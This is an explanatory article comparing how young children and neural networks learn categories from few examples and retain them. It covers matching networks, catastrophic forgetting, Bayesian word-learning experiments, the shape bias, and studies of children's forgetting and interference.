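# Learning from few examples and retaining it: young children, neural networks and their memory systems

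## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Few-example learning, which engineers call few-shot learning, means learning a new category or task from one or a handful of examples. Continual learning means learning new things one after another while keeping earlier learning. Young children are the standard example of learners who do both well, while artificial neural networks, the software behind current AI, have long been the standard example of learners that do both badly. A three-year-old who hears the word "zebra" once or twice over a picture book may well use it correctly for the next zebra she meets, and she still knows what a horse is. A network that already recognises horses may stop recognising them if an engineer then trains it only on hundreds of zebra pictures.

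Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) write in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* that a child can learn the concept of a giraffe "from a single picture in a book", while the best deep learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples. They offer the giraffe as an illustration and cite no experiment for it. On retaining old skills, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) call humans "excellent continual learners" in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* and judge that deep networks almost completely lack this ability.

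### Three questions inside one claim

The zebra case combines three questions: how many examples the learner needs for the new category, how much total experience it has had before seeing them, and how much of its earlier learning it retains afterward. Studies measure these separately, and a learner can do well on one and badly on another.

Vinyals and colleagues, for example, trained a network on 1,200 handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. They then gave it one drawing of each of 20 characters that were not in the training set, and had it label new drawings of those 20. It labelled 93.8% correctly, where guessing would give 5%. The network needed only one example of each new character, but it had already been trained on about 24,000 drawings of other characters.

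A second test, on photographs, shows how much earlier experience matters. Vinyals and colleagues removed 118 categories from a large image collection, trained on the rest, and gave one labelled picture from each of five removed categories. An ordinary image classifier they used for comparison scored 87.6% when the 118 categories were chosen at random, but 59.8% when they were all the dog categories, so that training had included no dogs. Dog breeds are hard to tell apart anyway, which must explain part of the drop. Comparing raw pixels, which involves no training, scored about 42% on both sets, so missing experience probably explains part of it too.

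A three-year-old who sees a zebra has already spent three years looking at animals, toys and pictures while adults named them. She may also have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others before seeing any data. The number of zebras she has seen measures neither her earlier experience nor this bias.

The Omniglot network loses nothing it has already learned when it is given a new character, because its weights do not change. The labelled drawings of the character are part of its input, so once they are removed, the network retains nothing about that character. The number of examples it needs does not measure either kind of retention.

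### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by the neurons of the brain. Each connection between two units has an adjustable number, its weight. A picture enters the network as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each point. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights of their connections, adds them up, applies a simple transformation and passes the result on. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "horse" or "zebra". The pattern of activity in the layers between input and output is the network's representation of the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual description, in which early layers respond to edges and basic shapes and deeper layers to combinations of them, such as faces. The network learns these features during training, without anyone programming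 them by hand.

Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a picture, compares the scores with the correct label and computes one number for how wrong they are, the error or loss $L$. It then works out, for each weight $w$, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

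Here $\partial L / \partial w$ is the steepness and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, the steepness is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight becomes 0.48. Each step changes very little, so training repeats it an enormous number of times. Developers of large models begin with pretraining, a long first round on a large general dataset. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then run shorter rounds on narrower data, called fine-tuning.

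Each training step lowers the error only on the examples in use at that moment. Since the same weights serve every category, a step that improves the answer for zebras can worsen the answer for horses. Engineers therefore shuffle their data, so that steps on horses repair the damage done by steps on zebras. Training on a block of zebras alone leaves that damage unrepaired, and researchers call the severe loss that can follow catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that a network that loses a first task while training on a second can learn both if the trainer mixes them, a procedure known as interleaved training. The loss therefore does not simply come from the network running out of room.

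*Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) points out that people clearly do not learn by shuffling all the data and going through them repeatedly. Young children do not see a balanced, randomly ordered sample of all their past experiences every day.

The same problem helps explain why most models stop learning when they go into use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. "Freeze" means that the weights stay fixed, whatever users type. A developer who wants to add knowledge cannot safely train on the new material alone, and in practice must either mix old data with new or retrain from scratch at great expense. Safety is another reason to freeze models. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that users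 could push a model that updated itself after every conversation into bad behaviour, and that the results of tests run before its release might no longer hold.

Developers update frozen models from time to time, often through further fine-tuning, without repeating the whole of pretraining. Between updates, the models change little. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models in use as "largely static". In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) contrast this with children, who learn from birth, and propose a design meant to close the gap.

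A frozen model can still adapt to examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. If a language model is given a definition of an invented animal and two sentences that use the word, it will usually use the word properly in a third. In-context learning takes very few examples, though it depends on a vast amount of pretraining. Because it leaves the weights unchanged, it cannot damage old knowledge, but it also does not last. When the conversation ends, the model no longer has the definition unless the surrounding software has saved a note and puts it into the next input. Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a range of attempts to carry such learning over into later use and finds no universal recipe among them.

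### How people store a memory

Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory. Short-term memory holds about four items, or chunks, for some 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them, according to the estimates in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Long-term memory has a very large capacity and can last a lifetime, according to the summary of the standard model in *A New Conceptualization of Human Visual Sensory-Memory*. A language model's input is only loosely comparable to short-term memory, and its weights to long-term memory. The largest inputs mentioned in the Transformer article hold about 25 novels' worth of text, far more than four chunks.

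*Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) applies the stages of memory to word learning. In encoding, the child registers the sound "zebra", the animal and the link between them. In consolidation, the new memory becomes stable and harder to disrupt over hours, days or longer. In retrieval, she reactivates the memory when she hears the word again or wants to say it. Retrieval also strengthens the memory, so a test can help her learn the word.

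Wojcik observes that most studies of word learning test children straight after teaching them. Such a test shows what a child has encoded through fast mapping, the first quick guess at what a new word refers to. It cannot show retention, meaning what the child can still recall or recognise after a delay, so it leaves that half of the zebra claim untested.

The hippocampus is a structure deep in each temporal lobe. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which supports perception, language and reasoning. Sridhar, Khamaj and Asthana (2023), in *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory*, link the hippocampus and its surroundings to declarative memory, which is conscious memory of things such as facts and events. Skills and habits depend largely on other systems. In the classic account, the hippocampus stores a new memory first, and over time the memory comes to depend on the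 neocortex instead. More recent work complicates this account. A review, *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, describes memories that change in form as well as location, and a hippocampus that can stay involved. The theory of complementary learning systems builds on the same division between the two regions. It holds that fast learning in the hippocampus and slow learning in the neocortex together prevent interference.

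### What each kind of study can show

No single method reaches all three questions.

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching children new words | How many examples children of a given age need, and what remains after a delay | How much experience they brought with them |
| Recordings of what children see | How often, and in what form, things turn up in daily life | Which of those sightings a child learned from |
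| Experiments on networks | What a change in the data, their order or the network's size causes, since the experimenter controls all of these | Whether brains work in a similar way |
| The same task for people and networks | How the two perform under matched conditions | How far their different pasts explain the result |
| Theory and simulation | Whether a proposed mechanism could produce the behaviour | Whether the brain uses that mechanism |
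| Brain imaging | Which regions are active as a person forms or recalls a memory | Whether the memory depends on that activity |
| Networks with added memory parts | Whether the part reduces forgetting in that network | Whether its counterpart in the brain has the same effect |

Results from children, adults and machines are also not interchangeable, and comparisons of forgetting are especially easy to get wrong. A frozen network will give the same answers after ten years in storage, because only further training changes its weights. People lose memories with the passage of time, through failures of retrieval, and through interference from other learning. Of these, van de Ven and colleagues consider retroactive interference, the loss of earlier learning caused by later learning, the closest match to forgetting in networks. So the share of words preschoolers forget over a month and the drop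 in a network's accuracy after it learns a second task may measure different things, even if the percentages are similar.

Adults are also poor stand-ins for children. *Related memories exhibit interference during learning in adults but later retrieval* reports an experiment in which adults and children learned locations on a map and later learned more locations, some on the same map and some on a new one. Adults learned the new locations more slowly on the map they already knew, while children learned at about the same rate on both maps. On a later memory test, children remembered the first locations less well if they had since learned others on the same map, but adults showed no such loss. A study of adults alone would have wrongly suggested that children's interference occurs during learning, and a study that tested children only during learning would have found no interference.

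Machines also differ from one another. Lampinen points out that research on continual learning long relied on small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, and argues that large pretrained models suffer much less interference. But Transformer's article reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Whichever is right, a small network that stops recognizing horses after training on a block of zebras is weak evidence about a model already trained on billions of pictures or pages of text.

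## Experiments on learning a category from a few examples in childhood

When an adult points at a Dalmatian and says a word the child doesn't know, the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things or that one pet, all of which fit the example. Researchers have known since Carey and Bartlett's 1978 experiment with an unfamiliar colour word that preschoolers often make a sensible first guess after hearing a word once or twice. To find out what a child has guessed, an experimenter names one or a few objects, then asks which other objects have the same name.

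### One terrier or three

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) reports the experiments of this kind that later researchers have most often repeated and disputed. In the best controlled of them, 36 children aged three and a half to five met a puppet, Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language and wanted help finding his toys. The experimenter picked up a toy, such as a terrier, and called it a "fep". She then held up ten other toys one at a time and asked whether each was a fep. Two were terriers, two were other dogs, four were other animals, and two were not animals. Each child also did the task with a vegetable and a vehicle.

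Half the children saw one example of each new word and half saw three. The experimenter said the word three times for a single terrier or once for each of three terriers, so every child heard it equally often. In a separate experiment, 22 adults chose from 24 photographs on a screen. The table gives the percentage of matching objects each group accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. It uses dogs as the example for all three.

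| Examples of a "fep" | Children: other breeds of dog | Children: other animals | Adults: other breeds of dog | Adults: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 40% | 17% | 76% | 9% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 6% | 0% | 16% | 1% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 75% | 8% | 91% | 4% |
| Three different animals | 88% | 62% | 91% | 87% |

Children who saw three terriers called "fep" hardly ever accepted another breed as a fep, although all three terriers would also be feps if the word meant dog. A learner who only eliminates wrong guesses would therefore learn nothing from the two extra terriers. A learner who counts how often a word goes with a feature would learn nothing from them either, because the word went with dog features exactly as often as with terrier features. Xu and Tenenbaum call the children's inference a response to a suspicious coincidence, because it would be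 odd to meet only terriers if the word covered all dogs.

In an earlier version, another 36 children picked toys freely from all 24, and the same pattern appeared less clearly. They chose 31% of the other dogs after one example and 13% after three examples of one breed. Many children picked only a few toys, so Xu and Tenenbaum switched to yes-or-no questions.

Both experiments used categories, such as dogs, that the children had probably already formed, so the children only had to work out which of these a new word named. Learning a new category from three examples would be harder. Xu and Tenenbaum doubt that the children were merely translating "fep" into a word they knew, since many preschoolers do not yet know "vegetable" or "vehicle". The two researchers also mention similar results with invented objects. Broad words do seem harder to learn in daily life. Choe and Papafragou (2025) note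 that researchers have long seen young children struggle with nouns as broad as "animal". Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults use such words less, and that children may forget examples spread over weeks before they can put them together.

### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum explain the narrowing with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The learner starts with a set of possible meanings, or hypotheses, and gives each a prior probability, which is how plausible it seems before any examples. She then multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of meeting those examples if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

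$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis and $X$ is the set of examples. For the likelihood, Xu and Tenenbaum assume that whoever supplies the examples draws them at random from everything the word covers. If a word covers 10 things, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/10, and the chance of drawing a particular series of three is 1/1,000. For $n$ examples that all fit the hypothesis, this gives the size principle:

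$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}$$

If any example does not fit a meaning, the likelihood of that meaning is zero. Suppose a learner considers three meanings, "Dalmatians", "dogs" and "animals", with sizes of 1, 10 and 100 (invented to show the arithmetic), and at first finds "dogs" by far the most plausible.

| Meaning | Size | Prior | Prior × likelihood, one Dalmatian | Probability | Prior × likelihood, three Dalmatians | Probability |
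|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.1 | 99.2% |
| Dogs | 10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 44% | 0.0008 | 0.8% |
| Animals | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.0000001 | below 0.001% |

To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include poodles. The sum is about 45% after one Dalmatian and under 1% after three. If the three examples had been a Dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier, the learner would rule out "Dalmatians" and give "dogs" a probability of more than 99.9%.

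The likelihood alone can't explain how a learner generalises from a few examples. If she gave the same prior to every possible collection of objects, including odd ones such as "this Dalmatian and that teapot", the most probable meaning would always be the smallest collection that fits the examples. That collection contains only the examples themselves, so she would never extend the word to anything else. To generalise, she must already treat most conceivable meanings as extremely unlikely, which is an inductive bias in the strict sense. Xu and Tenenbaum leave open where this bias comes from, and say that priors may be innate or acquired.

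Their data give some evidence that part of it is learned. After one example, adults extended the word to 76% of the other dogs and children to only 40%. In the toy calculation, changing the three priors to 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01 raises the chance of accepting the poodle from 45% to 76%. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that a new noun usually names a category at the level of "dog", called the basic level.

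### The dispute over the three examples

Xu and Tenenbaum's experimenter left all three examples in view. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected that this mattered more than the number of examples. People who see three nearly identical peppers side by side can compare them, notice that each has a dark green patch near the stem, and reject peppers without it. On this account, attention and memory produce this narrowing of the category, so learners who see the examples one after another should not show it.

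They tested 58 adults. With all the examples on screen together, participants accepted 48% of the basic-level matches (other peppers, for example) after one example and 11% after three, much as Xu and Tenenbaum had found. When the three examples appeared one at a time for a second each, the result reversed: participants accepted 31% after one example and 53% after three. Showing six examples in succession did not restore the narrowing, though under the size principle six should be much stronger evidence for a narrow category than three.

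In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) noticed that the experiments also differed in trial order. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults had all seen the single examples first, while participants in Spencer and colleagues' one-at-a-time experiments saw the sets of three first. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 adults each, varying the order, the timing, the grouping of trials and whether the same made-up word returned. They measured the narrowing as an effect size, the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. When single examples came first, the effect was very large, between 1.1 and 1.4, whether the pictures appeared together or in succession. When sets of three came first, it was about zero with the pictures together and slightly negative with them in succession.

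Lewis and Frank's explanation is that someone who has just seen three green peppers takes the next green pepper as a fourth example, and so interprets even a single example narrowly. One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. Giving the fourth pepper a different name made no difference, although people usually expect different words to have different meanings. They suggest that participants paid little attention to the names, and they call their account of the slight reversal highly speculative.

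Still, the evidence favours them on the main point. Spencer and colleagues ran two supplementary experiments with the sets of three first and all pictures in view, and concluded that order did not matter. The gaps between conditions in those experiments were 8 and 4 percentage points, compared with 38 in their first experiment. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) avoided the problem of order by comparing separate groups of people in a test on 511 online participants. Their unpublished summary reports the narrowing with both simultaneous and successive examples. The children Xu and Tenenbaum tested also each saw either single examples or sets of three, so trial order cannot account for the children's results.

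In ordinary life, a child may meet one Dalmatian in the park and another a month later, rather than seeing pictures of them seconds apart. The narrowing looks much weaker when the encounters are separate. In Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell's *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, adults learned words from a series of separate encounters and tended to settle on "dog" even after five Dalmatians. Wang and Trueswell (2019), in *Spotting Dalmatians*, found the same preference in 32 children aged three to five, who heard simple statements such as "I see a puziv!" In this experiment, the children settled on "Dalmatian" only when they were also learning a word for another kind of dog. In a second experiment with 20 children, some also settled on "Dalmatian" when the adult added "It's a kind of dog." A brief explanation from an adult may therefore help a child learn such a word more than several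 extra examples.

The most troubling result for the Bayesian account comes from *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (2015). Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's procedure with 41 children and asked parents which of the 30 kinds of toy their child could already name or recognise by name. They first ran the Bayesian model on 1,000 simulated children who knew different numbers of categories. The more categories a simulated child knew, the more it narrowed a word's meaning, since a child needs both "dog" and "Labrador" as possible meanings to choose between them.

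The real children did the reverse. Across the whole group, the narrowing was nearly three times smaller than in the original and was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. It came from the children who knew fewer categories, who accepted 26% of the other breeds after one example and none after three examples of the same breed. Children who knew more categories showed no difference. When Jenkins and colleagues tied ribbons to two of the three toys to show that the three were different objects, the less knowledgeable children again narrowed the word's meaning and the more knowledgeable ones did not. Since adults do show the effect, Jenkins and colleagues propose that it fades as children learn more categories and returns later.

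That result comes from small samples. Each half of the split had about ten children per condition, the knowledge scores came from parents' reports, and the ribbon experiment reused the one-example group from the first experiment. The result counts against the simple version of the model, in which more knowledge should always sharpen the inference, but it gives little reason to doubt the more basic finding that a preschooler can learn the approximate range of a word from three examples in a few minutes. A recent article, *Word learning as category formation*, similarly argues that the narrowing is real but that mechanisms other than Bayesian inference could produce it.

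### The shape bias and how children acquire it

To extend the name of a completely unfamiliar object, a child first has to decide what kind of similarity matters. Landau, Smith and Jones examined this in 1988. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* (Yee, Jones and Smith, 2012) describes the usual task. The experimenter shows a child a made-up object, says "This is a dax", and sets out three more objects: one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. Asked for the dax, two-year-olds mostly choose the one with the same shape. This preference, called the shape bias, gives a child a usable meaning from one example.

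Yee and colleagues report that the shape bias grows markedly between 18 and 24 months, and that the number of nouns a child knows predicts it better than her age does. The bias is late or missing in children with delayed language. According to one explanation, the attentional learning account, the bias develops in steps as vocabulary grows. A toddler first learns individual names, such as "ball", "cup" and "chair", largely by hearing them often. Most of these early nouns name things that are alike in shape. After learning enough of them, she picks up this pattern and begins to look at shape whenever she hears a new noun. From then on she needs fewer examples to learn a noun.

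A correlation between vocabulary and shape bias would fit this account, but it could also arise because children who attend to shape learn more words. Training studies can distinguish between these explanations. In 2002 Linda Smith and colleagues taught toddlers the names of a few made-up categories, each organised by shape, at an age when children do not yet reliably show the bias. The toddlers began to extend new names by shape and to learn object names faster outside the laboratory. Yee and colleagues cite this study with two others that taught the bias early, at 17 to 19 months, and describe the gains in everyday noun vocabulary as marked.

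The gain in ordinary nouns is important because the lessons contained none of the words that the toddlers went on to learn at home. The lessons seem to have taught them a way of learning words. A two-year-old who extends "dax" correctly after one example did not learn the rule from that example, since one red, furry dax fits "red things" and "furry things" just as well. She already knew the rule, which the toddlers in the training studies had learned from a handful of categories. The Omniglot network's one-example learning also depended on earlier training, so some fast learning is the result of slower learning that came before it.

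It is less certain how much gradual learning the shape bias requires. To find out what develops before it, Yee and colleagues gave 55 children aged 18 to 24 months the dax task and a test of recognising familiar things from "caricatures", plain grey models made of two to four simple blocks. A chair, for instance, would be little more than a seat and a back. They also tested ten other children every three weeks from the age of 18 months, for up to six months. Children succeeded with the caricatures before they showed the shape bias. This order may seem surprising, because matching two identical simple shapes looks easier. Yee and colleagues infer that toddlers first work out the general shape that all chairs or all hammers share, and only then notice that names depend on shape. Ten children is a small sample for a claim about the order of development, and the order alone does not prove that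 the first ability causes the second.

The shape bias helps a child learn names for solid objects at the level of "chair". As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, it does not explain how she learns that the same animal is a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal, or how she learns words for materials. To learn these words, she needs something closer to comparing several examples, or help from an adult.

### Learning when most examples have no name

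Most of the examples of a category that a child sees are unnamed. On a walk, a toddler may hear "dog" for two dogs and pass five others that nobody names. LaTourrette and Waxman (2019) tested whether unnamed examples also help two-year-olds learn a category. They showed each child a series of objects from one unfamiliar category, then a new member of that category next to an object from a different one. A child who has learned the category tends to look longer at the object from the different category.

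The children formed the category equally well whether the experimenter named every object or only the first two. They failed when the experimenter named none of the objects or only the last ones, so the total number of names cannot explain the difference. LaTourrette and Waxman interpret this to mean that an early name prompts the child to start looking for what the objects have in common, after which unnamed objects help to fill in the category. Engineers call learning from such a mix of named and unnamed examples semi-supervised learning.

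Older children also need few names. In Qiu and Leong's *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), children aged five to seven did about as well when they heard the category's name in one of six learning trials as when they heard it in all six, though many scored so close to perfect that extra names had little room to help. A child who learns a word from two named examples may therefore have also used many unnamed ones. Experiments that present only named objects measure a narrower kind of learning than children do at home.

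### Built-in constraints or learned ones

Many psychologists have held that children have constraints specific to word learning. Ellen Markman's proposals are the best known, including that children assume a new word names a whole object rather than a part of it, and things of the same kind rather than things that merely go together. Xu and Tenenbaum summarise the supporting experiments. In one, three-year-olds who heard a new name for a German shepherd were more likely to extend it to a poodle than to a bone. There is also evidence that children learn words from a few exposures at 13 to 18 months, before most have a large vocabulary to generalise from.

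Earlier experience could explain the preferences of three-year-olds. It less obviously explains the evidence from 13-month-olds, though they too have spent a year looking at objects while people talked.

In *Get Your Facts Right*, Holland, Mather and colleagues (2016) asked whether extending a name to new objects takes a special ability. Preschoolers in earlier work had extended a new word to similar objects but not a new fact, which suggested that words were special. But that fact was "my uncle gave it to me", which there is little reason to expect of other objects of the same shape. Holland and colleagues told three- and four-year-olds either this fact about an object, that it was called a modi, or that it was "from a place called Modi". The 61 children who could still pick out the original object extended the place of origin to objects of the same shape much as they extended the name,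 and significantly more than they extended the fact about the uncle.

This makes it less likely that children extend words using a mechanism specific to words, although the "fact" they extended contained a name-like word, which may have helped. It does not show that the mechanism is learned, because a general ability to guess which properties members of a category share could be as inborn as any constraint on nouns.

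Under the size principle, a learner without prior preferences could never go beyond the examples, so some preference must be in place at the start. The training studies show that at least one powerful preference can come from experience, and several computer models of quite different types have acquired a shape bias from vocabularies in which names follow shape. But Yee and colleagues point to a gap in all these accounts. Before a child can notice that names follow shape, she must be able to see that two differently built tractors have the same kind of shape. Their caricature results suggest that this ability is also still developing at 18 months, and that it is more closely tied to the number of object names a child can say than to her age.

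## Experiments on what children remember and what new learning erases

The Mr. Frog experiments tested children within minutes of their hearing the word "fep", so they cannot show whether the children still knew it a week later. Fewer experiments have left a delay between the lesson and the test. Their results vary far more than the results on first guesses, mainly because the experimenters taught and tested the words in different ways.

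Carey and Bartlett's 1978 experiment tested children's memory of a new word after a delay. A preschool teacher asked each three-year-old to fetch "the chromium tray, not the blue one", and the only other tray was olive green. Seven to ten days later, as Wojcik reports, eight of the 19 children showed they understood the word when choosing among nine objects. Guessing would have produced about two correct answers. So a child can keep a word after a very brief exposure, but more than half of these children did not show that they had. Ten weeks after that test, the children heard the word twice more, and a week or so later ten of the 19 understood it. Vlach and Sandhofer add in *Fast mapping across time* (2012) that the children had a short reminder of the word just before the test.

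Some later experiments produced much higher figures. Vlach and Sandhofer cite one by Waxman and Booth in which every child could still pick out a newly named object after a week. Researchers came to use "fast mapping" for both the quick guess at a word's meaning and the lasting memory of it, as if the guess guaranteed the memory.

### Five minutes later

In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) showed two-year-olds familiar objects together with an unfamiliar one and asked for an object by an invented name. The children were excellent at choosing the unfamiliar object, but five minutes later they were very poor at finding it again by name. They remembered the first four names of the session, however, if the experimenter had also named the object directly after they chose it.

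How well children do on a word-memory test depends heavily on the foils, the wrong objects offered alongside the right one. Suppose a child heard yesterday that an odd wooden toy is a "dax". If the experimenter sets the toy beside a cup, a shoe and a ball, the child can choose it without remembering anything, because she knows what the other three are called. She may also choose it because new things attract her. If the other objects are odd toys that are equally new to her, she has to remember which one went with the word. Wojcik notes that most of the earlier successes came from the easier test, and that Horst and Samuelson used the harder one.

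Two-year-olds in the choosing task could also work out the new name by elimination, and names learned this way seem to be remembered especially poorly. *Where's the Advantage?* (2021) reports experiments with preschoolers and adults. In these, 39 children averaging nearly four years old readily gave a new name to a new object, but they forgot such names much more than second names for the same objects, which they could not have worked out by elimination.

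How much children seem to remember also depends on the test. In *Why Word Learning is not Fast*, Munro, Baker and colleagues (2012) taught 49 children averaging 33 months eight invented names for unusual toys, saying each name six times. When the children had to find the named toy among four objects, they were right 69% of the time after about five minutes and 73% of the time a few days later. Two of the three other objects were familiar, so elimination probably helped. Saying the names was much harder: the children could repeat an average of 5.7 of the eight straight after the experimenter, but a minute later, with the toy in front of them, they could produce only 1.5. That number fell again by five minutes and then held steady for days. Munro and colleagues conclude that children have trouble storing the word in the first place, since a failure of consolidation would have lowered scores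 between the five-minute test and the one several days later.

Children can also learn a word well before they can reliably remember it. Infants of 12 months can learn a name by noticing which object keeps appearing when they hear it. Vlach and DeBrock (2019), in *Statistics Learned Are Statistics Forgotten*, found that children do not reliably remember names learned this way after a five-minute gap until they are about four.

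### A month later

Vlach and Sandhofer measured forgetting over a longer period, with a single new word and no reminder. In their experiment, 54 three-year-olds each played a game of measuring six odd objects with a ruler, a pencil, a string or some pennies. In one of the six rounds the experimenter said, in passing, "Let's measure the koba." To test the children's memory, a second experimenter, who did not know which object had the name, put all ten things on the table and asked for the koba. Eighteen children took the test immediately, 18 a week later and 18 after a month.

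About 70% of the children chose correctly when tested immediately, just over 30% after a week and just over 10% after a month. With ten objects on the table, guessing would give 10%. Nearly all the undergraduates who played the same game knew the koba immediately, but significantly fewer did after a week or a month. The steep early loss followed by a slower one is typical of forgetting curves, which Hermann Ebbinghaus first described in the 1880s.

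Vlach and Sandhofer then gave another 162 three-year-olds kinds of help that earlier experiments had often included. Some children heard that the next toy was special. Others heard this and then heard the name six times instead of once. A third group had both kinds of help and also said the word themselves. Just over 60% of the children in this last group still knew the koba after a month, and their performance did not decline significantly over time. The other two groups did forget. Because each group received everything the previous one had, the experiment cannot show whether saying the word aloud would have been enough alone. The percentages are also rough, since each test had only 18 children. Even so, with a minute or so of extra teaching, most children remembered a word that nearly all children forgot without it.

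What the child learns about the object can have a similar effect. Wojcik describes an experiment by Booth in which three-year-olds learned new words for six objects. They heard what three of the objects could cause to happen, and other facts about the remaining three. Minutes later, they knew both sets of words equally well. After 6 to 15 days, they understood only the words for the objects whose effects they had learned about.

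### When new learning erases old learning

In these experiments children forgot as time passed, without any lesson designed to disturb the memory. Retroactive interference is the closer match to forgetting in networks. Darby and Sloutsky (2014), in *The Cost of Learning*, tested for it with three games on a computer. A child saw two pictures, such as a cap and a turtle, and predicted whether they would reappear beside Mickey Mouse or Winnie the Pooh. After each prediction she found out whether she was right. The first and third games had the same answers, and the second had different ones. Some pairs reused the objects from the first game in new combinations, and some did not, as in this illustration:

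| Kind of pair | Games 1 and 3 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Cap and turtle go to Mickey; lamp and boat go to Mickey | Cap and lamp go to Pooh; turtle and boat go to Pooh |
| Unique | Rabbit and sofa go to Pooh | Sock and car go to Mickey |

Each game had 40 trials, with a minute's rest between games. Darby and Sloutsky analysed 25 children aged about five and 24 adults, all of whom had learned the first game well. At the start of the third game, the children did far worse on the overlapping pairs than they had at the end of the first, and their earlier learning gave them no clear head start. They did not have this trouble with the unique pairs, although they had practised both kinds at the same time. The adults lost much less, and about equally on both kinds. In a later article, Darby and Sloutsky wrote that preschoolers are vulnerable to "catastrophic levels" of interference,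 borrowing the adjective researchers use for forgetting in neural networks.

A second experiment suggests that adults avoided interference in the first by using the background colour, which had changed with the game and so indicated which answers applied. When Darby and Sloutsky kept the colour the same throughout, 33 adults also forgot more of the overlapping pairs than of the unique ones. Interference in 23 children was about as strong as before, which suggests that children had not been using the colour.

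Darby and Sloutsky tentatively attribute the difference to how people store the pairs. A learner who has stored "the cap goes to Mickey" has to overwrite it when the cap moves to Pooh, but one who has stored "the cap with the turtle goes to Mickey" can keep it, because that combination never goes to Pooh. Young children find it harder to store such combinations. The results fit two other explanations less well. If any demanding new lesson disturbed memories that had not yet settled, memory for the unique pairs should have worsened too. If people lost old answers because they suppressed them to learn new ones, adults, who are better at suppressing, should have lost more than children.

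An experiment with older children limits the first of these conclusions. In *Nonspecific Retroactive Interference in Children and Adults*, Fatania and Mercer (2017) gave 59 children aged six and seven two minutes to study a list of 20 words and tested them five minutes later. The children recalled about 5.5 words when they sat quietly in between and about 3.5 when they did spot-the-difference puzzles. Adults recalled almost as many words after the puzzles as after a rest. When a new group of children had more time to study and recall the words, the puzzles no longer reduced recall. Unrelated activity therefore seems to damage memories that children have only half formed. Darby and Sloutsky's pupils, by contrast, had practised each pair ten times before the next game began.

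### Whether time undoes the interference

Darby and Sloutsky (2015), in *When Delays Improve Memory*, repeated the three games on a different schedule. Gorder (2015) gives the scores for 82 children aged four and five in *'Delayed remembering'*, Ohio State University's account of the work. In each of the first two games, the children's scores rose from about 60% to about 90%, where guessing would give 50%. Half of them played the third game on the same day and again began at about 60%, as if they had never seen the original pairs. The other half played it two days later and began at nearly 85%.

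Darby and Sloutsky compared two groups and tested each child on the original pairs only once after the second game, so no individual child was shown to remember tomorrow what they forgot today, as Gorder describes it. But the group that waited had no further practice, so it must have kept the original pairs in memory through the second game. The same-day failure therefore seems to be at least partly a temporary inability to retrieve them. A network that forgets horses after training on a block of zebras does not recover them after two days without training, so the children's loss was less like catastrophic forgetting than it appeared from the same-day scores.

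In a second experiment, the delay helped only when the children had enough information to form complex memories, such as one linking two objects and a character. The two-day delay included two nights, so sleep may have contributed, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of sleep from that of time.

Benear, Ngo and colleagues (2021) did not find the same improvement in *Understanding relational binding in early childhood*. They showed animated tours of pairs of similar places, such as a red house and a blue house, to 59 children aged four or six. In each place the children saw pairs of things, such as a bear and a book, each for five seconds. Half the pairs overlapped, meaning that one thing appeared in both places with a different partner. The children took a test on two tours immediately and on two others the next day, at home with a parent. At both ages, they remembered the overlapping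 pairs less well than the unique ones, and they were no more accurate on either kind after a night's delay. Before the adjustment for verbal ability, both age groups did clearly worse after the delay.

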